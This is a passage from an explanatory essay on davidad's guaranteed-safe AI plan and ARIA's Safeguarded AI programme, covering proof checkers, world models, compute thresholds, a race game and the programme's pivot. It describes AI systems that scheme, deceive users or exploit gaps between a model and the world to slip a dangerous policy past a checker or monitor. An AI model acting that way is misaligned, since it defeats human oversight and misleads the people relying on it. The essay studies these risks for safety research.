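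AI has also become better at writing the proofs that the sealed computer itself would need. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38% of the theorems sampled from a verified file system. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from seL4 but failed to prove it after about a minute.

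Later work gave the models more freedom. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave whole theorems to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and let it decide how to prove them. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that reads a software project, writes a proof, runs the checker and revises its work. The agent did better than earlier tools for the same proof assistant. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning mathematical proofs about packing spheres.

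These results support davidad's idea that an untrusted AI can do the creative part of a proof, since the checker will reject a proof that contains a mistake. They are weaker evidence for his plan as a whole. The earlier benchmarks for software proofs mostly left out programs that run at the same time and share memory, which operating systems have to manage. A program or a theorem is also already written down in full, while people would still have to build the model of the world, which davidad called "the hard part, actually!"

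### Where the alignment problem goes

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the plan in a comment under davidad's 2022 post. His example was an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell but not the molecule, on a plate and do nothing else of importance. Soares then noted an "obvious" difficulty: finding a policy that provably does this essentially means building and aligning an artificial general intelligence.

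Davidad agreed that the search needs something close to general intelligence, but thought that the specification and the checker would keep the search aimed at the right objective. He also accepted that the plan "would route around the central problem" if that problem is building an AI that humanity could defer to forever. The plan does not need such an AI, because a scheming AI that cannot get a dangerous policy past the checker is merely unhelpful.

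Soares's second point is harder to answer. An AI that can find the policy also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. An engineer who makes mistakes in a bridge model is unlikely to happen on the one design where those mistakes would kill people. A superintelligence might look for that design, if it could work out where the model differs from the world. Davidad expected that modellers would have to patch only a few such holes. He thought that existing data leave most questions about unknown physics open, even for a very intelligent reasoner. This argument covers new physics better than ordinary omissions, such as a well-known chemical reaction that the modellers left out.

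The set of models has to be wide enough to include one in which a dangerous policy visibly does harm, but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. Soares told davidad that if this balance was possible, a toy example should be able to show it, and davidad agreed. Someone who co-wrote the 2023 explanation later reviewed it and was still concerned about the lack of prototypes.

Another reviewer of that post proposed a robot factory as a test case. The reviewer thought running one was about the least an AI would have to do to be useful, and found it "quite implausible" that anyone could prove it safe with davidad's method. Ammann describes an arrangement that would make the proof easier, in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier then has to show only that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next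 couple of steps. In a factory, the simple controller might do this by stopping every machine. That would prevent many accidents, but it would do nothing about robots that had already left the factory with a hidden flaw.

### Proofs about a model and safety in the world

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain faults, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

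Dickson thought a good enough model of living things was far out of reach. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, scientists would have to simulate years of activity in all 36 trillion cells of a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. He also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof.

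Ammann replied that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature itself. For a virus, she would ask whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires a model of a tiny patch of the cell's surface. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would err on the safe side by forbidding some helpful gene therapies. To identify the machine, she suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

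The virus example shows that a guarantee can need much less detail than Dickson assumed. It also shows how a guarantee can fail. A test for proteins that open the cell would miss a harmful sequence inserted directly into the cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a possibility Dickson had mentioned. Adding that route to the model is fairly easy once someone thinks of it, but a superintelligence could think of another route before people do.

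Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, made a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He said a world model does not solve the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time studying the threats directly.

Ammann's answer includes a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to a cautious backup when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds commented that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. But the monitor helps only if the difference appears early enough for the backup to act. It could catch a pump that wears out faster than expected, but it might miss a policy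 that doesn't visibly depart from the model until it causes a catastrophe.

Ammann limits her claims to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do. Another commenter asked how to build a cautious but truthful model of human psychology. One reader responded by suggesting a limit on how many bits of information the AI may ever send to people, though nobody knows what a safe number would be. Davidad's own method is to assume very little about how people behave, which is harder to do for a pivotal process because it has to work among people who may resist it.

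## From the post to the ARIA programme, and what changed

Davidad's plan needs governments as well as mathematicians, because countries would have to agree on the aims of a pivotal process (problem 3) and enforce compute thresholds almost everywhere (problem 11). In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he wrote that this did not require a world government, because dangerous AI seemed to need large amounts of computing hardware, which states could control as they do highly dangerous substances.

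### Limits on training

In a separate 2023 proposal, Davidad described two thresholds for regulating AI training. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, a developer could train a model only under the supervision of state or international inspectors. A fixed share of the computing budget would go to oversight, and the inspectors could pause training if the model looked too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above the Horizon threshold, the rules would forbid training by default. An exception would need a supermajority of an international board of experts and the consent of every party to the rules.

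Both limits would rise slightly every day so the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capabilities. The board could also lower them quickly if someone found a way to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

The proposal counts nearly all the computation used to produce a model since September 2021. Suppose a company spends 10^24 operations adapting a model that took 2 × 10^25 to train, and uses text from another model that took 5 × 10^25. The adapted model counts as 7.1 × 10^25 operations, about seventy times the last step alone, so the company could not stay under a limit by dividing the work into stages. Davidad left licensing developers, tracking chips and checking developers' figures for later work, though a global limit would have little effect without some way to check compliance.

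By late 2026 governments had adopted much milder compute rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which its developer must assess and reduce. A 2025 California law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents. The US government had a reporting rule with the same threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of these rules forbids training above a certain size, and none applies worldwide.

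*Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports this lighter use. Compute correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early, but it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so the paper recommends using it as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny. Davidad's Horizon threshold relies more heavily on compute, since even a harmless model above it would need unanimous international consent.

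In the roadmap he gave Kolly and Segerie, the major laboratories would formally agree in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest, to invest more in the plan. An international consortium would follow by 2029, early enough that people who wanted rapid progress would not see it as a slowdown. He imagined something like the International Space Station, with different companies and countries contributing different parts.

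The roadmap was supposed to begin with small experiments in 2023, including a "toy infra-Bayesian 'Super Mario'". One reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy had no idea what this could mean, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Someone who had co-written the explanation later thought that davidad had skipped the experiments and gone straight to building a coalition, and that he had done much better at this than expected. The same person had also come to see international coordination as an even bigger bottleneck than before.

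### The gatekeeper programme

Public money allowed davidad to start without the laboratories. ARIA gave Safeguarded AI a budget of £59m, and its first programme thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), appeared that February. The thesis gives the name "gatekeeper" to the verified system that checks an AI's safety proof before release. It divides the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection:

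- Scaffolding would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Teams would build a language and software in which experts who are not mathematicians could write models and specifications, along with a proof checker.
- Machine learning would answer the claim that a provably safe AI could not compete. A team would train a controller that performed better in simulation than uncertified ones and also had proven limits on its risk.
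- Applications would answer the claim that nobody would use such a system. At least one organisation would run one in practice.

Davidad now planned to model much smaller worlds than in the post. He wanted problems that scientists already understood and that were hard mainly because they had many interacting parts, such as balancing an electricity grid. He aimed for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

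The thesis includes a sample specification. In words, it requires that

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

For a waterworks, the checker would compare two versions of events with the same weather and breakdowns, one in which the AI runs the pumps and one in which it does nothing. A resident counts towards the limit only if they fall ill in the first version but not in the second. This is more definite than the "divergence" that Wei Dai had asked about, although people still have to define "harmed". If the AI has replaced the human operators, "doing nothing" means that nobody runs the pumps, so even a careless policy might pass. The modellers would have to use the old operators as the baseline instead.

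*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which davidad and his co-authors published in May 2024, generalised the design. The general version needs only a world model, a specification and a verifier, and each can take several forms. The world model, for example, might be a simulator learned from data or a set of human-audited equations. Other researchers could therefore work on the approach without accepting infra-Bayesianism or a pivotal process. Co-author Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, became the programme's scientific director.

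### When two rivals would both choose safety

The pivotal process remained in the first thesis as its "most aspirational theory of change". If the programme showed that safe AI could end the danger within 15 years, and earn enough money in the meantime, rival powers might each find it in their interest to cooperate. Davidad supported this argument with a simple game-theoretic model.

Two players each choose either the safe design or mainstream AI. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident that leaves both players with nothing, compared with 0.6% for the safe design. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident, and losing to it is worth 0.1. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.

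The safe design earns about 17% as much as mainstream AI for ten years, and after that the danger is over and the restriction ends. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, about 59.5% of all value lies beyond those ten years. The safe design therefore keeps

0.169 × (1 − 0.595) + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

of the full value. These assumptions give each player the following expected payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
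|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so both will choose safety if they expect it of each other, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. They will both race if they expect each other to race.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance, p, that mainstream AI causes an accident. Against a safe rival, racing is worth about 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.03, which exceeds the 0.66 from not racing once p falls below roughly 34%. A government that puts the risk at 20% would then race whatever its rival did, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The cooperative outcome therefore requires both a good safe design and two governments that each put the risk above roughly a third.

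### What the teams have produced

In June 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, many in category theory, logic or probability. Together they are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page marked at least seven as closed, including Kosoy's. They may have reached their planned end, but the page gives no results for them.

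The applications area began with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, SAILS, worked on drug supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but the demonstration promised in the first thesis has not yet appeared. ARIA's account includes no certified controller, no proven limit on risk and no measured improvement over existing methods.

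### The pivot

The machine-learning area never properly started. ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single non-profit, which would work in secret. Dalrymple explained that a method for making AI provably meet any specification would also help people who had harmful specifications. A board would therefore govern every release, and its only task would be to ensure that the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

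In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, davidad told colleagues that he would probably reject them all. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Davidad quickly agreed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the non-profit METR supported this. Ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills ARIA had intended to pay for.

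ARIA moved the £18m to tooling. The tools would be open source, and davidad hoped AI companies would train models on them, partly because proofs are much harder to game than tests. The change saved time, but commercial companies would now build the capable AI, and the board in the original design would have no control over them.

ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for the applications area, which was meant to show that people could use powerful AI through a much safer channel than a general chatbot. It did so because rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This undermines the gatekeeper as a defence for the whole world, because an attacker who can download a dangerous model has no reason to go through a gatekeeper. A company that runs a power grid may still want one.

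Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, succeeded davidad as director in 2026. That May, she judged in the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was "less likely". The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot easily break into. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

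| Part of davidad's plan | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Single domains, such as a power grid | Software and hardware first, other domains later |
| Specification | Limits on the risk of harm | The same, starting with security properties |
| Fairness | Stakeholders deliberate before each release | Research on combining people's preferences |
| Proof | AI searches and a verified checker decides | The same, on a much larger scale |
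| Powerful AI | A model adapted in a secure laboratory | Fleets of AI agents using open-source tools |
| International agreement | The most ambitious goal | Less likely, so resilience comes first |
| Shutdown timer | Not included | Not included |
| Compute thresholds | Not included | Not included |

Cybersecurity suits the method because much less of the world needs modelling. It is also urgent because AI is making attacks easier. In ARIA's new projects, "blue teams" build and verify software in eight-week sprints while a "red team" tries to break it. By November 2026 ARIA had backed eight projects with £22m. The projects' targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call offered £2.5m to £3.5m per team, with a deadline of 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

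Progress outside the programme supports davidad's reason for the pivot. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This progress also raises the standard for ARIA's teams, whose tools will have to do something that a commercial model could not do without them.

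### Davidad's change of mind

Davidad had also become much less afraid of AI itself. In 2012 he had not worried about it, because he expected advanced minds to be drawn towards good values. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, and Davidad concluded that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without any wisdom.

Language models partly restored his earlier view. They learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals, whereas AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned purely by playing to win. In his *Dialogue* with Alfour (2026), davidad argued that the leading models had "grokked", or deeply understood, what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He considers goodness a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would discover for themselves because it explains so much.

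He does not think the models always behave well. A student who understands calculus can still make a mistake in an exam, but will probably improve with practice. Similarly, he expects models to become better when they reflect on themselves and help train their successors. He told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, that the default path would probably end well, though he put the remaining risk at 5–8% and called it unacceptable. He did not explain how he calculated this figure, and they left the evidence for a later conversation.

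His view has changed a lot since 2023, when his answer to problem 10 was to avoid relying on humanlike minds for transformative tasks. He now wants AI systems that grew out of human culture to do much of the work of ending the danger. He would not tie them to that culture forever, and thinks it would be a mistake for humans to try to keep control of most of the distant future.

He has also lost most of his hope in international governance. In 2023 he spoke in favour of it at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, and he still thinks a pause that year would have been better. By 2026 political interest had faded, freely available models were close to having dangerous capabilities, and China's chip industry was advancing. He no longer believed that regulation could stop powerful AI from spreading. He argued that a pause now would delay the well-behaved systems that people need for defence.

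His lower estimate of the risk makes agreement harder in his own game-theoretic model. With an 8% chance of an accident, racing against a safe rival is worth about 0.91, while joining the rival in working safely is worth 0.66. The 8% is not quite the same measure as the accident risk in the thesis, but governments that share his optimism would have less reason to hold back from racing.

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, thinks that neither humans nor language models have discovered a natural abstraction of good. In his view, human morals work in familiar situations but fail badly outside them, and a real discovery should help with questions people still fight over, such as abortion. Davidad answered that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks but is extremely serious once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour replied that many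 people see moral weight from the start, and that most babies could not survive without their parents either. Davidad had said that he only partly grasped the abstraction himself, so Alfour's reply does not refute him, but it leaves open how anyone could tell whether a model had grasped it.

Davidad told Vals that disagreement does not prove there is no truth to find, since physicists still disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. This is only a partial answer to the objection, because physicists agree on many experiments that could prove a theory wrong, and ethics has few such tests.

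Alfour also questioned how davidad had reached his view. Davidad regained much of his confidence by talking to language models, and thinks that people with over a thousand hours of experience can judge a new one in about two hours. Alfour warned that long conversations also change the person, including whose opinions they take seriously. Davidad agreed, but said the models adapt to the person much faster. That is hardly reassuring, because a model that adapts quickly to its listener may also be good at fooling them, which is the worry behind problem 7 on his list.

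Vals pointed out that many users catch Opus 4.5 lying, and asked why anyone should rely on such impressions instead of pausing, since a pause would reduce the risk under a wider range of views. Davidad's optimism rests partly on a theory that goodness is what the largest coalition of minds across possible worlds would support, even though those minds cannot communicate. A commenter called this "only a promissory note" and asked whether the coalition's aims would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

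Davidad still wants proofs partly because he accepts that current models often deceive their users. He would trust the models to "have their heart in the right place" but not to avoid mistakes, and he expects formal verification to help remove the remaining errors and deceptions from what they build. Ammann is more cautious and considers it an open question whether the models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This disagreement matters little for code with a sound specification, because the checker does not depend on the author's honesty. It matters more for the specification, which AI assistants help write, and for the advice that models give people directly, which has no certificate.
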